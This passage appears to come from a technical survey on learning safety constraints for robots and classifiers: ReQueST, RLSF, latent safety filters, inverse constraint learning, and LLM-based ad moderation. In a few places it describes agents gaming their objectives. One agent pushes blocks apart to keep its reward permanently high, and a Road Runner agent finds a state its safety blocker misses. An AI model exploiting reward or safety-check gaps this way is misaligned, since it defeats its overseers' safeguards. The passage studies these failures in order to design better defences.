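J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J(τ) estimates how useful a label would be, p(τ) is the trajectory's likelihood under the dynamics model, and λ sets how realistic the trajectory has to be. ReQueST makes one query for each of four versions of J:

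- disagreement between the networks, which often leads to states near a boundary
- high predicted reward, which reveals bad behaviour that the networks mistake for good
- low predicted reward, which supplies examples of unsafe states
- distance from everything labelled so far

Which type of query matters most depends on the task. In a simulated car race, leaving out the low-reward queries hurt performance the most, because unsafe states were rare unless the program searched for them. In a simple navigation task, only the disagreement queries made a difference when left out.

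The navigation task had a goal and a trap on a flat square. The agent started in the corner far from the trap during training and near the trap during testing. Two comparison methods collected labels only for states that the agent reached in training. They never learned about the trap, and their agents failed in 75% of test runs. ReQueST's networks correctly classified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

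This test favoured ReQueST. The researchers gave it the correct rules of motion instead of a learned dynamics model, and a program answered the queries. They also chose starting points that kept the comparison methods away from the trap. When training and test used the same starting point, ReQueST did no better than those methods and sometimes did worse. Imagined queries are therefore most useful when the agent will later meet states it seldom visits in training.

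The best value of λ also differed between tasks. For navigation, the program had to be free to place the agent anywhere, regardless of how it got there. In the car race, unrestricted trajectories were incomprehensible, and the method worked best when every imagined step had to follow the dynamics model. People can't label images they can't understand, so in tasks with images the dynamics model limits the quality of the queries.

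Collecting data for the model can also be dangerous. Reddy and colleagues collected theirs through random behaviour, which may put a real machine into unsafe states. They point out that the same model can be reused for many later tasks, and that recordings of careful experts could replace the random behaviour.

### From a simulated user to paid contractors

The next trial replaced both the random behaviour and the simulated user with people. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) built a three-dimensional arena where an agent sees only what is in front of it and must collect three apples. One version has no walls, and falling off the edge is unsafe.

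Contractors first explored the arena while trying to stay safe. The researchers trained a dynamics model on these recordings and used it to generate video clips. A contractor then drew a curve for each clip instead of choosing among three labels. The curve ranged from −1 to 1, rising as the agent approached an apple and turning negative near the edge.

| Task | People | Material | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
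| Exploring the arena safely | 20 | 15,000 trajectories, about 10 million frames | 160 hours |
| Rating random imagined clips | 1 | 500 curves | 8 hours |
| Rating clips with very high or low predicted reward | 1 | 200 curves | 2 hours |

Rating took only 6% of the 170 hours. More ratings would have helped little, since performance levelled off after about 250 curves, but the dynamics model kept improving smoothly with more recordings. In a project like this, the number of labels matters less than the number of hours of safe exploration people can record.

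Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than training with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, depending on the size of the arena. The standard agent fell off the edge more than 900 times during training even in the best case. All of ReQueST's unsafe events in training were mistakes by the contractors who recorded the explorations. The trained ReQueST agent made very few errors, but it collected only two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent collected all three.

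The researchers say they didn't try very hard to prevent the contractors' mistakes, and that more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. On a real machine, a fall during data collection does the same damage regardless of who is steering.

In a second version of the arena, the reward depended on the distance between two blocks. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart, which gave it a permanently high reward, and collected hardly any apples. ReQueST's agent could do the task because its rewards came from the contractors' ratings, which were negative near the blocks. It still touched the blocks more often than it fell off the edge in the first version, because the blocks were hard to avoid in the smaller arenas.

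Simple labels of "good", "neutral" and "unsafe" worked much less well than curves. With them, the agent barely collected one apple, because only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten. The agent failed to learn the task, so this result doesn't show that yes-or-no labels are inadequate for safety. The researchers also had to supplement the curves with a programmed bonus for eating an apple, because the curves alone would have rewarded an agent for standing next to one.

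When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a fall, the agent was about as safe as before. It didn't need examples of falls because the ratings already indicated when it was near the edge. Learning without such examples depends on a visible warning before the failure. The researchers mention a case that lacks one, in which a robot holds a porcelain cup over a stone floor and only the opening of the gripper separates "safe" from "broken".

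The vacuum cleaner's loose rug would be a problem for the same reason. If nobody has recorded the robot braking on it, the dynamics model has no data from which to predict that the rug will slide. An imagined clip would probably show a normal stop, and even a careful person would label it safe. Labelling more such clips would not correct the mistake.

In the car race, too, a real user later replaced the simulated one, in the comparison by Kazantzidis and colleagues described earlier.

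### One label for a whole run

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) introduces a method, RLSF, that reduces the number of labels in two other ways. One label can cover a whole run, and the evaluator sees only runs that contain something new. As in Low and Kumar's method, a run or a shorter segment of it counts as unsafe if any moment in it was unsafe.

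Each state then takes over the label of every segment that contains it. RLSF estimates the probability that a state is safe as

g / (g + b),

where g is how often the state occurs in safe segments and b how often it occurs in unsafe ones. If this is below one half, the state counts as unsafe. Suppose one label covers each of the vacuum cleaner's runs:

| Place | In safe runs | In unsafe runs | Estimate | Verdict |
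|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | 40 | 10 | 0.80 | safe |
| Hallway leading to the stairs | 4 | 10 | 0.29 | unsafe, although it is safe |
| Over the top step | 0 | 10 | 0 | unsafe |

If every label is correct and every state occurs in the labelled data, an unsafe state always gets an estimate of zero, because it never occurs in a run labelled "safe". The only possible errors are then safe states classed as unsafe, as with the hallway. In practice, a neural network estimates values for states missing from the data, and it can make errors in both directions. Shorter segments reduce the bias against places like the hallway, but they require more labels.

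To find new runs, the program converts each state into a short code that is usually the same for similar states. It shows a run to the evaluator only if the run contains enough states whose codes haven't appeared in the labelled data. The number of queries therefore falls as the agent runs out of new places to visit. With about 2,000 queries, this worked better than choosing runs at random or choosing those for which the network's predictions were most uncertain.

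RLSF showed the evaluator on the order of 1,000 runs, while two comparison methods received labels for every run, on the order of 10,000. By this rough measure, about a tenth of the runs needed labels. The table shows selected results. For the first four tasks, it gives the share of steps that were unsafe, and for the last three, the total cost per run, where each violation costs 1. RLSF's numbers are averages over six runs, while the final column gives the best run of an algorithm that was given the true costs.

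| Simulated task | Runs shown | Labels in total | RLSF | Costs known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling within limits, simple robot | 890 | 890 | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Circling within limits, car | 1,063 | 1,063 | 0.54% | 0.84% |
| Swimming up to a line | 647 | 647 | 0.01% | 3.91% |
| Walking below a speed limit | 4,170 | 4,170 | 0.05% | 0.16% |
| Reaching a goal among obstacles, simple robot | 7,892 | 7.9 million | 35 (limit 40) | 34 |
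| Reaching a goal among obstacles, car | 3,867 | 3.9 million | 41 (limit 40) | 42 |
| Pushing a box among obstacles, simple robot | 6,409 | 6.4 million | 31 (limit 35) | 26 |

RLSF was about as safe as the algorithm that knew the costs, though it usually earned somewhat less reward. But the last three tasks took much more labelling than the number of runs suggests. The robot touched small obstacles only briefly, so Chirra and colleagues had every step labelled, and each run had 1,000 steps. At one second per label, the 7.9 million labels in the first obstacle task would take a person about 91 days without a break. This is close to the 111 days that Saunders and colleagues' method would have taken with a Pong agent that was already careful.

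A script supplied all the labels, so nobody had to spend those 91 days. The agent also commits violations while it learns, so the method is limited to simulation or to settings where violations do no lasting harm. These violations help because when the learned constraint wrongly permits a state, the agent goes there and the evaluator can correct the mistake. A state that the constraint wrongly forbids tends to stay forbidden, because the agent avoids it.

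Some labels can be reused for a different robot. Chirra and colleagues trained a four-legged robot without new labels, using costs learned from the simple robot after removing all information about the robot's own body. In the circling task, the four-legged robot was unsafe in 0.18% of steps, compared with 0.63% when it trained with the true costs, but it earned about a quarter less reward.

*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) uses only 200 labels, each for a whole run, to select recorded runs that seem safe enough to imitate. Each run has 1,000 steps, so the labels cover about 200,000 states. On a simulated running robot, 19% of the selected runs were unsafe, but a policy that imitated the selection had a cost of 6.6, below the limit of 20. When the labels gave each run's total cost instead of a yes or no, 24% of the selected runs were unsafe and the policy's cost rose to 31.

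The numerical labels thus gave no advantage. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a measured margin is worth many yes-or-no answers, because a margin shows how far a single state is from the limit, while the total cost of a run doesn't show where the costs arose. According to the paper, a few simple features of the state are enough to tell safe from unsafe in these tasks. A low label count on such benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to how many labels are needed when safety is harder to recognise.

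### Scripted answers and human ones

A simulated labeller applies the designer's rule exactly, but people may not. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) compared human and simulated labels in a navigation task where each label named the skill an agent was showing. Researchers familiar with the task gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes, or roughly three seconds each, and disagreed with the simulated labeller on 30% of them.

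Part of the disagreement was random, but the more important part was systematic. People often accepted trajectories that the script rejected for ending just outside a target region. These labels had nothing to do with safety, so we can't assume the 30% applies to safety labels. But if people judged a safety limit the same way, they would often label states just beyond it as safe. These false-safe errors would fall near the boundary, where labels matter most.

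A labeller who is consistently lenient moves the whole safety boundary outwards. Adding random noise to a scripted labeller doesn't reproduce this, because random errors on both sides of the boundary partly cancel out. *COLLIE* (2026) gave random labels to all states in a band around the boundary and found that its method remained robust, but this doesn't show that the method is robust to consistent leniency.

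The same paper reports good results with only 10 or 20 labels, and better ones with 40. It scores an agent by the number of safe states the agent learns to reach, so agents that explore widely within the limits score higher. The score doesn't measure how often an agent broke those limits.

### One review for many advertisements

Google has applied related methods to advertising, where the safe set consists of the ads that its policies permit. Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, describe a system in which a large language model does the reviewing. The model is too expensive to run on every image, so the system spreads each review over many similar ones:

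1. Collect suspicious images, such as those that resemble known violations or come from accounts with earlier violations.
2. Remove duplicates and images that already have a label, and select a varied sample from the rest.
3. Ask the language model whether each selected image breaks the policy.
4. Copy its answer to stored and incoming images that are nearly identical.
5. Use all the labelled images to find new suspicious ones.

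People contributed only at the start. Policy experts wrote several versions of the question and tested them on a small set of labelled images.

The researchers ran the system on 400 million images from 30 days, under a policy that restricts nudity and other sexual content. The language model reviewed about 400,000 of them, or one in a thousand. Copying its answers to similar images doubled the number of violations found. The system labelled about twice as many images as an earlier model that didn't use a language model, and it was more precise. It helped prevent more than 15% of users' views of images that broke the policy.

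Step 4 relies on the cluster assumption, that similar cases have the same label. This is usually reasonable for near-duplicates, but it is weakest where a small change to an image decides whether it breaks the policy. Qiao and colleagues found that the results depended strongly on how the system measured similarity. A wrong answer from the language model also spreads to every copy.

### Experts at the boundary

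Google's next system used far fewer reviews and had people do them. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, wanted to train small language models to recognise ads that break a policy, for example clickbait. They look for the cases that are hardest to tell apart:

1. A language model with a short description of the policy labels a large collection of ads.
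2. The program groups the ads labelled "clickbait" and the ads labelled "harmless" separately, and looks for groups that overlap.
3. In each overlap, it finds pairs of very similar ads with different labels and sends them to human experts. If there are too many, pairs that cover more of the collection have priority.
4. Half or more of the expert labels go into training the model, and the rest into testing it.
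5. The improved model labels the collection again, until its agreement with the experts stops rising.

Step 3 is close to querying in the region of disagreement, except that a single model's labels, which may be wrong, determine where the boundary seems to be. If the model confidently labels a whole group of violations as harmless, no overlap appears and the experts never see those violations.

Experts sometimes disagree about such ads, so Krause and Chang measure agreement with *Cohen's kappa*,

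κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the share of cases on which two labellers agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two people each call 5% of ads clickbait. They would agree on 90.5% of ads by chance alone, so an actual agreement of 95% gives a kappa of only 0.47. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

The trial used two sizes of Google's Gemini Nano model and two policies, one simpler and one harder. For comparison, the researchers trained each model on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. They used far fewer expert labels: about 400 for training and 250 for testing on the simpler policy, and about 250 for training and 150 for testing on the harder one.

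| Agreement with experts (kappa) | Simpler policy | Harder policy |
|---|---|---|
| Other experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd workers | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |

Krause and Chang treat the experts' agreement with each other as the upper limit for a model. The expert labels did not improve the smaller model's quality. It did as well with a few hundred labels as with 100,000, but on the harder policy it was barely better than chance with either number. The larger model improved by 56% on the simpler policy and 65% on the harder one, but it still agreed with the experts far less than they agreed with each other.

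These experiments reduced the number of training labels 250-fold and 400-fold. The 10,000 in the title refers to larger models that Google uses in production, for which Krause and Chang give neither label counts nor scores. Pairs of experts rated each case, so there were more judgements than cases.

It's unclear how much of the improvement came from choosing cases near the boundary. The expert labels were also more accurate, and about 40% of them were violations, compared with about 5% of the crowd labels. A model trained on a few hundred randomly chosen expert labels would have helped separate these effects. Krause and Chang do report that label quality matters. In their experience, a small expert set reliably beats a large crowd set only if the experts agree with a kappa above about 0.8.

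The test cases came from the same selection as the training cases, so the scores measure performance on difficult ads. They don't measure what share of all violations the model would let through. The harder policy had only about 150 test cases, which gives each of its scores a standard error of roughly 0.08 and makes the improvement on that policy less certain than the improvement on the simpler one.

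Policies and violations also change, so a boundary learned last month may be out of date. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that retrieves relevant examples and gives them to a language model along with the new ad. The paper reports that the system can enforce a rule against a new kind of violation within days.

Google's *Ads Safety Report* for 2025 states that the company blocked over 99% of violating ads before anyone saw them and reduced wrongful suspensions of advertisers by 80%. These figures cover all of Google's enforcement, so they don't show how well any one labelling method worked. The 99% figure also depends on knowing the total number of violating ads, including those nobody detected, which are the hardest to count.

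## When do learned constraints fail in new states?

A learned constraint can be accurate for the states in its training data and wrong for the states that a system meets later. Researchers call a difference between the two a *distribution shift*. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's constraint comes from labels and recordings in one flat. It can then fail for four reasons:

| Cause | Example | Typical error |
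|---|---|---|
| No labels near the new states | The next flat has a loose rug, and the old one had none | false-safe |
| Changed dynamics | On a damp floor, the robot needs twice the distance to stop | false-safe |
| A constraint that contains the old task's goal | The owner only ever drove to the kitchen, so the bedroom counts as unsafe | false-unsafe |
| A policy that seeks out the constraint's errors | A planner finds the one shortcut that the constraint wrongly permits | false-safe |

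It helps to keep these apart, because more labels of the usual kind solve only some of them.

### No labels near the new states

A label gives information about a distant state only if an assumption connects the two, and that assumption can be wrong, as we saw with smoothness. Demonstrations have the same limit. In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) infer penalties from routes across a grid of 81 cells. Like the owner's drive across twelve cells, these routes give no information about cells that no reasonable route passes through, so the researchers count only the constraints their method wrongly adds, not those it misses. The low error rates they report therefore leave out false-safe errors, which matter more for safety than the false-unsafe errors they count.

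The gap is harder to notice when a world model comes between the labels and the decision. In Nakamura and colleagues' method, the world model compresses each camera image into a short code, called a *latent state*, and the failure classifier and V both work on these codes. The resulting *latent safety filter* allows an action if V stays above a small limit, and otherwise substitutes the action estimated to be safest.

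Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how a safety filter can fail in states missing from the training data. A simulated car has to stay out of a rectangular zone, but the training data contain no drives into it. When the world model predicts such a drive, the predicted car jumps out of the zone to a safe place. No predicted image shows a failure, so the filter lets the simulated car drive in, even though the classifier may have judged every image correctly.

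Their remedy is to treat unfamiliar predictions as failures. Several networks learn to predict the next latent state, and their disagreement u serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The margin becomes

min { ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where ℓ(z) is the classifier's output for the latent state z, ε is the largest disagreement allowed and κ is a scaling factor. The program computes V from this new margin, so the filter also avoids states from which the car could no longer escape unfamiliar territory.

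Seo and colleagues tested this with 1,000 recorded drives, none of which entered the unsafe area. The table compares ways of deciding which predictions are unfamiliar.

| Test of unfamiliarity | Safe states accepted | Unsafe states rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, calibrated ε | 93% | 95% |
| Disagreement, ε higher by 0.3 | 98% | 43% |
| Disagreement, ε lower by 0.3 | 85% | 96% |
| Rarity of the latent state and action together | 98% | 87% |
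| Rarity of the latent state alone | 99% | 56% |

The last row has the same explanation as the jumping car. The world model predicts a familiar-looking state for an unfamiliar situation, so checking only the predicted state misses 44% of the unsafe states.

The results also depend heavily on ε. The researchers calibrated it on held-out recordings so that familiar drives would rarely cause a false alarm. This does not guarantee how many unfamiliar unsafe states the filter will catch. Here it caught 95% of the unsafe states, but with a slightly higher ε it would have caught only 43%.

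In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The training data were 3,000 runs, some safe and some unsafe. Each filter supervised the same task policy from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Share of actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
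| Known failures and unfamiliar predictions | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| The same, with a cruder measure of disagreement | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The new filter halved the failure rate, but one run in five still failed, even though the same task policy had produced the training data. The cruder measure, which doesn't separate lack of knowledge from randomness in how the blocks move, prevented slightly more failures, but mainly by keeping the arm from finishing. Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 failed runs on a real robot that pulls blocks from a Jenga tower, and fewer ended in a collapse with the new filter than with the plain one. Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that there are no unexpected disturbances or visual distractions.

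A latent state can also lack information a decision needs, like the photograph of the vacuum cleaner 20 cm from the stairs. According to *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), a safe and an unsafe state can share one latent state, so the filter must treat them alike. If its designers calibrate it to allow few failures, it rejects both states. More labels don't help if the encoder has already discarded the difference. The paper compares three designs: training a classifier on top of a finished world model, including the safety labels in the world model's training, and training a separate encoder on the safety labels alone.

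Some newer filters accept the constraint as a sentence. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests one on robot tasks such as grabbing, wiping and stacking blocks, with objects, colours and shapes not seen in training. The filter generalised better in some cases than in others. In a stacking task that tested colours and shapes separately, it did best when only the colours were new.

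### Text classifiers on unseen topics

Companies that run language models often use a second model, called a *guardrail*, to decide whether a request or an answer is acceptable. Here the safe set is a set of texts, and a new topic corresponds to a new region of states.

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tests this by removing whole topics from the training data. On three of the four topics, the classifier did about as well as after training on everything. On copyright violations, its accuracy fell to 62.2%. The paper calls this reasonable for a topic the classifier had not seen in training, but more than a third of the decisions were wrong. A likely explanation is that requests on many harmful topics resemble each other in tone and wording, while a request to reproduce a song's lyrics looks harmless. If so, accuracy on a new topic depends on how much it has in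 common with the topics in the training data.

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem, based on 32,460 human-labelled texts covering 15 unsafe categories. Different kinds of threat need different boundaries, and a single model has trouble representing them all. The paper's system first identifies the kind of threat a text might contain, then passes the text to a specialised classifier. It outperformed strong single models and generalised better to texts from outside the training domains. A designer can add a classifier for a new threat without retraining the others, but someone still has to notice the threat and label examples of it.

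Public benchmark scores can overstate how well a learned constraint works on new inputs. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), every model scored lower on new prompts than on public benchmarks. The smallest drop was 6.5 percentage points, and one model fell from 64.8% to 24.1%.

### When the dynamics change

On a dry floor, the vacuum cleaner needs 30 cm to stop from full speed, so a constraint that forbids full speed within 30 cm of the stairs is correct. On a damp floor with half the grip, it needs 60 cm. Although the stairs haven't moved and every label was correct, the constraint now permits full speed between 30 and 60 cm from the stairs, where the vacuum cleaner can't stop in time.

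Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, show that this weakness is inherent in constraints learned from demonstrations. They prove that the learner recovers what control theorists call the *backward reachable tube*, which contains the failure set, such as the location of the stairs, as well as every other state from which failure is inevitable.

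An expert who never fails also never enters a doomed state, because failure would follow. Forbidding only failed states therefore permits exactly the same successful behaviour as forbidding both failed and doomed states, and no number of safe demonstrations on the same floor can distinguish the two constraints. The theorem also shows that an ideal learner ends up forbidding both kinds of state, because it forbids the states that an unconstrained policy reaches and the expert does not, and these include doomed states.

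A planner that uses this constraint doesn't have to compute braking distances, as long as the dynamics stay the same. But which states are doomed depends on the brakes, the floor and the robot's weight. With better brakes, the same constraint would forbid states that have become safe.

The result qualifies a common argument for constraints. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a constraint keeps a state off limits whatever the rewards and dynamics are, while the effect of a penalty depends on both. The three driving scenarios described earlier support this when the rewards change. When the dynamics change, however, the constraint still forbids the same states, which may no longer be the right ones to forbid.

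One way to avoid the problem is to learn only the failure set and recompute the doomed states for each new system. The labels of visible failures that Nakamura and colleagues use would still be valid on a damp floor. The robot would need a new model of its motion, which requires driving data but no new safety labels.

Demonstrations under several kinds of dynamics may also help. If the owner drives on dry and damp floors, the braking distance differs between recordings but the stairs don't move. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study the corresponding problem for rewards, which carry over if the demonstrations come from sufficiently different dynamics. Their method cycles through all the available dynamics once, then collects demonstrations under those that most reduce uncertainty about the reward, which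 significantly reduced the number needed. They also prove how many demonstrations are enough to learn a reward that works under any dynamics, and the rate doesn't depend on how many kinds of dynamics are available. These results are for rewards, and may or may not hold for safety constraints.

A filter can also check for signs of change. The one in *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each prediction of the world model with what the robot then observes. It estimates from recent errors how far off the next prediction may be, and uses the lowest safety value within that range. On a damp floor, the vacuum cleaner would slide farther than predicted and become more cautious. But it has to brake at least once on the damp floor before the filter can detect the change, so it should first brake there at a safe distance from the stairs.

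### The same constraint on another robot

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) contains the best-known transfer tests. Its method, ICRL, is given the task reward and demonstrations from an expert that obeys an unknown constraint. ICRL alternates between training a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint and tightening the constraint wherever this policy goes and the expert doesn't. An extra term in the objective keeps the number of forbidden states small.

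The constraint came from the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that earns reward for moving away from its starting point. It moves backwards more easily than forwards, so the researchers forbade every position more than 3 units behind the start. They then trained a separate policy under the learned constraint for each of two other robots, an Ant with two disabled legs and a simple point robot that earns reward for circling the start at a distance of 10 units.

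With ICRL's constraint, both new robots reached the level of an expert. Two simpler methods failed because their constraints forbade so much that the robots could hardly do their tasks. One method was a plain classifier that separates the expert's states from those of an unconstrained agent, and the other was a variant of GAIL, the imitation method mentioned earlier. Under their constraints, the robots had no violations but earned less reward than a robot that ignored the constraint and had its runs cut short at the first violation.

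On the original robot, the GAIL variant had done as well as ICRL, so testing a constraint on the system that supplied the demonstrations doesn't show whether it will carry over to another system. As with PUCL, a low violation rate doesn't either.

Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023) repeated both tests in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, using a method designed for environments with random events. On the five robots that supplied the demonstrations, the share of steps with a violation was zero for three, 0.2% for a swimming robot and 11% for one balancing a pendulum. On the damaged Ant and the point robot, the new method did slightly better than ICRL, and far better than two other methods in both reward and violations. One of those two, again based on GAIL, was too cautious in the first study, and in the second it also had many more violations, so the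 direction of its errors was hard to predict. Both papers report the transfer results as learning curves without exact rates.

These tests are easier than the damp floor because the true constraint is a straight line that depends only on position and applies to every body. The point robot has no leg angles, so Anwar and colleagues had to relearn the constraint for it from the Ant's position alone, which they could do because they knew that only position mattered. The new robots also trained in simulation, where they could find out how early to turn round without mistakes doing any damage.

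### A constraint that contains the old task's goal

Learned constraints can also fail by being overcautious, as they were in the first study. A learner that can't tell dangerous states from states the expert had no reason to visit forbids both.

Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, try to separate them. Their method, called TCL, works like this:

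1. Learn an overall reward r that explains the demonstrations.
2. Have the designer list the features on which the task's reward may depend.
3. Among all rewards based on those features, find the one, r_p, whose policy comes closest to the demonstrated behaviour.
4. Treat the remainder, r_c = r − r_p, as the constraint.
5. For a new task, replace r_p with the new task's reward and keep r_c. Permit a state-action pair only if its r_c is no lower than the lowest value in the demonstrations.

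Suppose the owner always drives the vacuum cleaner from the hallway to its dock in the kitchen, going around a loose rug. The designer says that the task concerns only the distance to the dock. The learner might arrive at these scores:

| Place | Distance to the dock | Overall score r | Explained by distance, r_p | Remainder r_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In front of the dock | 0 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hallway | 3 m | −3 | −3 | 0 |
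| Loose rug | 3 m | −9 | −3 | −6 |
| Bedroom | 8 m | −8 | −8 | 0 |

The lowest overall score in the recordings is −3, in the hallway. A constraint based on r would therefore forbid the bedroom as well as the rug, and the robot could never clean there. The lowest remainder in the recordings is 0, so a constraint based on r_c forbids only the rug.

Step 3 attributes as much as possible to the task, which is a weakness if the constraint depends on the same features as the task. If the robot had to stay within 5 metres of the dock for safety, the learner would attribute this to the task and drop the rule when the task changed.

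In the main test, a simulated robot had to carry an object on a tray without tilting the object more than 15 degrees. TCL learned from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object. Jang and colleagues then tested it in 6,000 simulated settings, with the bar and two new objects, and trained a new policy under the learned constraint. TCL succeeded in up to 89.1% of cases. With new objects, it led the next best method, ICRL, by up to 72%. ICRL and two other methods did similarly well when the starts and goals resembled the demonstrations, but their success rates dropped sharply with new objects.

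The researchers also measured how well each method separated the constraint from the task reward in 100 simple navigation problems. TCL's learned constraint had almost no correlation with the true task reward, while the other methods' constraints correlated strongly with it. In two further tasks, following a wall at a fixed distance and wiping a curved surface with enough pressure, TCL had the lowest violation rate on new shapes. After learning from 16 demonstrations with a bar, a real robot arm also carried a T-shaped object.

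TCL's constraint evaluates each moment separately, so it can't express a rule such as "avoid the blue areas until you have reached a green one". *ILCL* (2025) tests rules of this kind. In new environments, TCL, ICRL and three other methods broke the rules in more than 85.9% of runs, except for one method on one task. A run counted as a violation if it contained a single wrong step. These methods also did badly in the environments they had learned from, so changed conditions were not the only problem.

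ILCL searches for a logical formula that every demonstration satisfies and other behaviour breaks. In one task, the robot had to stay more than 0.2 units from red areas and more than 0.25 from blue ones until it came within 0.08 of a green one. In one formula that ILCL found, these distances were 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081. ILCL had the lowest violation rates in the new environments, which were 1.5 times as large and had different layouts. But even in the training environments for this task, its violation rate reached 32.5%.

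### Whose goal does the constraint contain?

The same mixing occurs when the labels are preferences from many people. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, assume that people want different things but agree on what is unsafe. They prove that if everyone dislikes unsafe behaviour strongly enough, a single reward model learned from unlimited data ranks every safe run above every unsafe one. They also prove that if one group supplies a large enough share of the answers, the model ranks all runs exactly as this group does. The model then mixes the shared safety rule with that group's goal.

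They tested the consequences on six simulated robot tasks, using programs in place of the people. In this table, a reward of 1 matches a method that knows the true safety rule, and a violation score of 1 matches an agent that ignores safety.

| What the agent uses besides the new task's reward | Reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| A reward model learned from preferences about safety alone | 1.04 | 0.01 |
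| A reward model learned from mixed preferences, equal weight | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills learned from mixed preferences | 0.92 to 0.93 | 0.02 to 0.03 |

The two reward models have similar training procedures and differ mainly in whether the answers mix safety with personal goals. Mixing them reduced the reward by about a fifth and increased violations fivefold, though violations remained rare. This is a good reason to ask people about safety separately, as Kazantzidis and colleagues do.

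The results were worse when one group supplied ten times as much data as the others. With a high weight on the learned reward, the agent stayed safe but did well only on tasks that suited the majority. With a low weight, it earned high rewards but broke the safety rules on many tasks.

The method in the last row first learns a set of skills, each of which matches some group's preferences and should therefore be safe. A second policy then chooses among these skills to earn the new task's reward, so the method doesn't add the two rewards. Unequal data hardly affected it, changing average reward and violations by less than 0.02. But it depends on correct safety labels, and violations increased when the researchers flipped answers at random.

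### A policy that seeks out the constraint's errors

A constraint with very few errors can still fail often if a planner uses it. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 candidate plans, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe yet allowed. Suppose also that such plans score highest. The planner then picks an unsafe plan whenever there is at least one, which has a probability of

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

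| Candidate plans | Risk if 0.1% are unsafe yet allowed | Risk if 0.001% are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 9.5% |

Checking randomly chosen plans would show an error rate of 0.1% and miss the problem. A better planner makes the problem worse because it compares more plans.

The assumption about scores matters more than the assumption of independence. If errors were unrelated to scores, the chosen plan would be unsafe with a probability of 0.1%, however many candidates there were. But staying safe usually lowers a plan's score. The vacuum cleaner loses time by going around the rug, so a plan that cuts across it and wrongly passes as safe scores higher than all the plans that take the detour. Independence still affects the risk. If the 1,000 plans are variations on 50 routes, and the constraint is wrong about either all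 variations of a route or none, the risk is 4.9%.

Reducing the risk for 1,000 plans to 1% by improving the constraint everywhere requires an error rate of about 0.001%. By the earlier formula for a threshold, this takes about 300,000 random labels instead of 2,995. Checking the plans that the planner ranks highest takes far fewer labels. On average, only one of the 1,000 plans is unsafe yet allowed, and it is at the top of the ranking, so an oracle that works down from the top needs two labels on average to reach the first safe plan. With 10,000 plans, it needs 11. This works only if the oracle can judge a plan before the machine carries it out.

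ReQueST applies this idea during training by asking people to label imagined behaviour with a high predicted reward. The Road Runner agent had no such checks, and it eventually found a position in which the Blocker failed to detect that the agent was about to die.

A safety filter can have this problem even if the task policy isn't searching for errors. The formula for V contains a maximum over all actions, so the filter itself searches for the action with the highest predicted safety. The prediction is sometimes much too high for unfamiliar actions, and the maximum tends to select these overestimated actions. In Seo and colleagues' block task, the plain filter proposed unfamiliar actions whose safety it overestimated, and the stack fell.

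Two established methods make value estimates more pessimistic without measuring how unfamiliar an action is. In this test, 33% and 41% of runs failed with these methods, compared with 30% for the plain filter and 20% for the filter that treats unfamiliar predictions as failures.

### What the successful transfers had in common

In the successful cases, the constraint depended on quantities that had the same meaning before and after the change:

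| Method | What the constraint was about | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| ICRL | position | the robot's body and task |
| TCL | tilt of the carried object | the object, the start and the goal |
| ILCL | distance to coloured areas, and their order | the layout and size of the space |
| Glazier and colleagues' method | colour of a cell, type of move | the layout of the grid |

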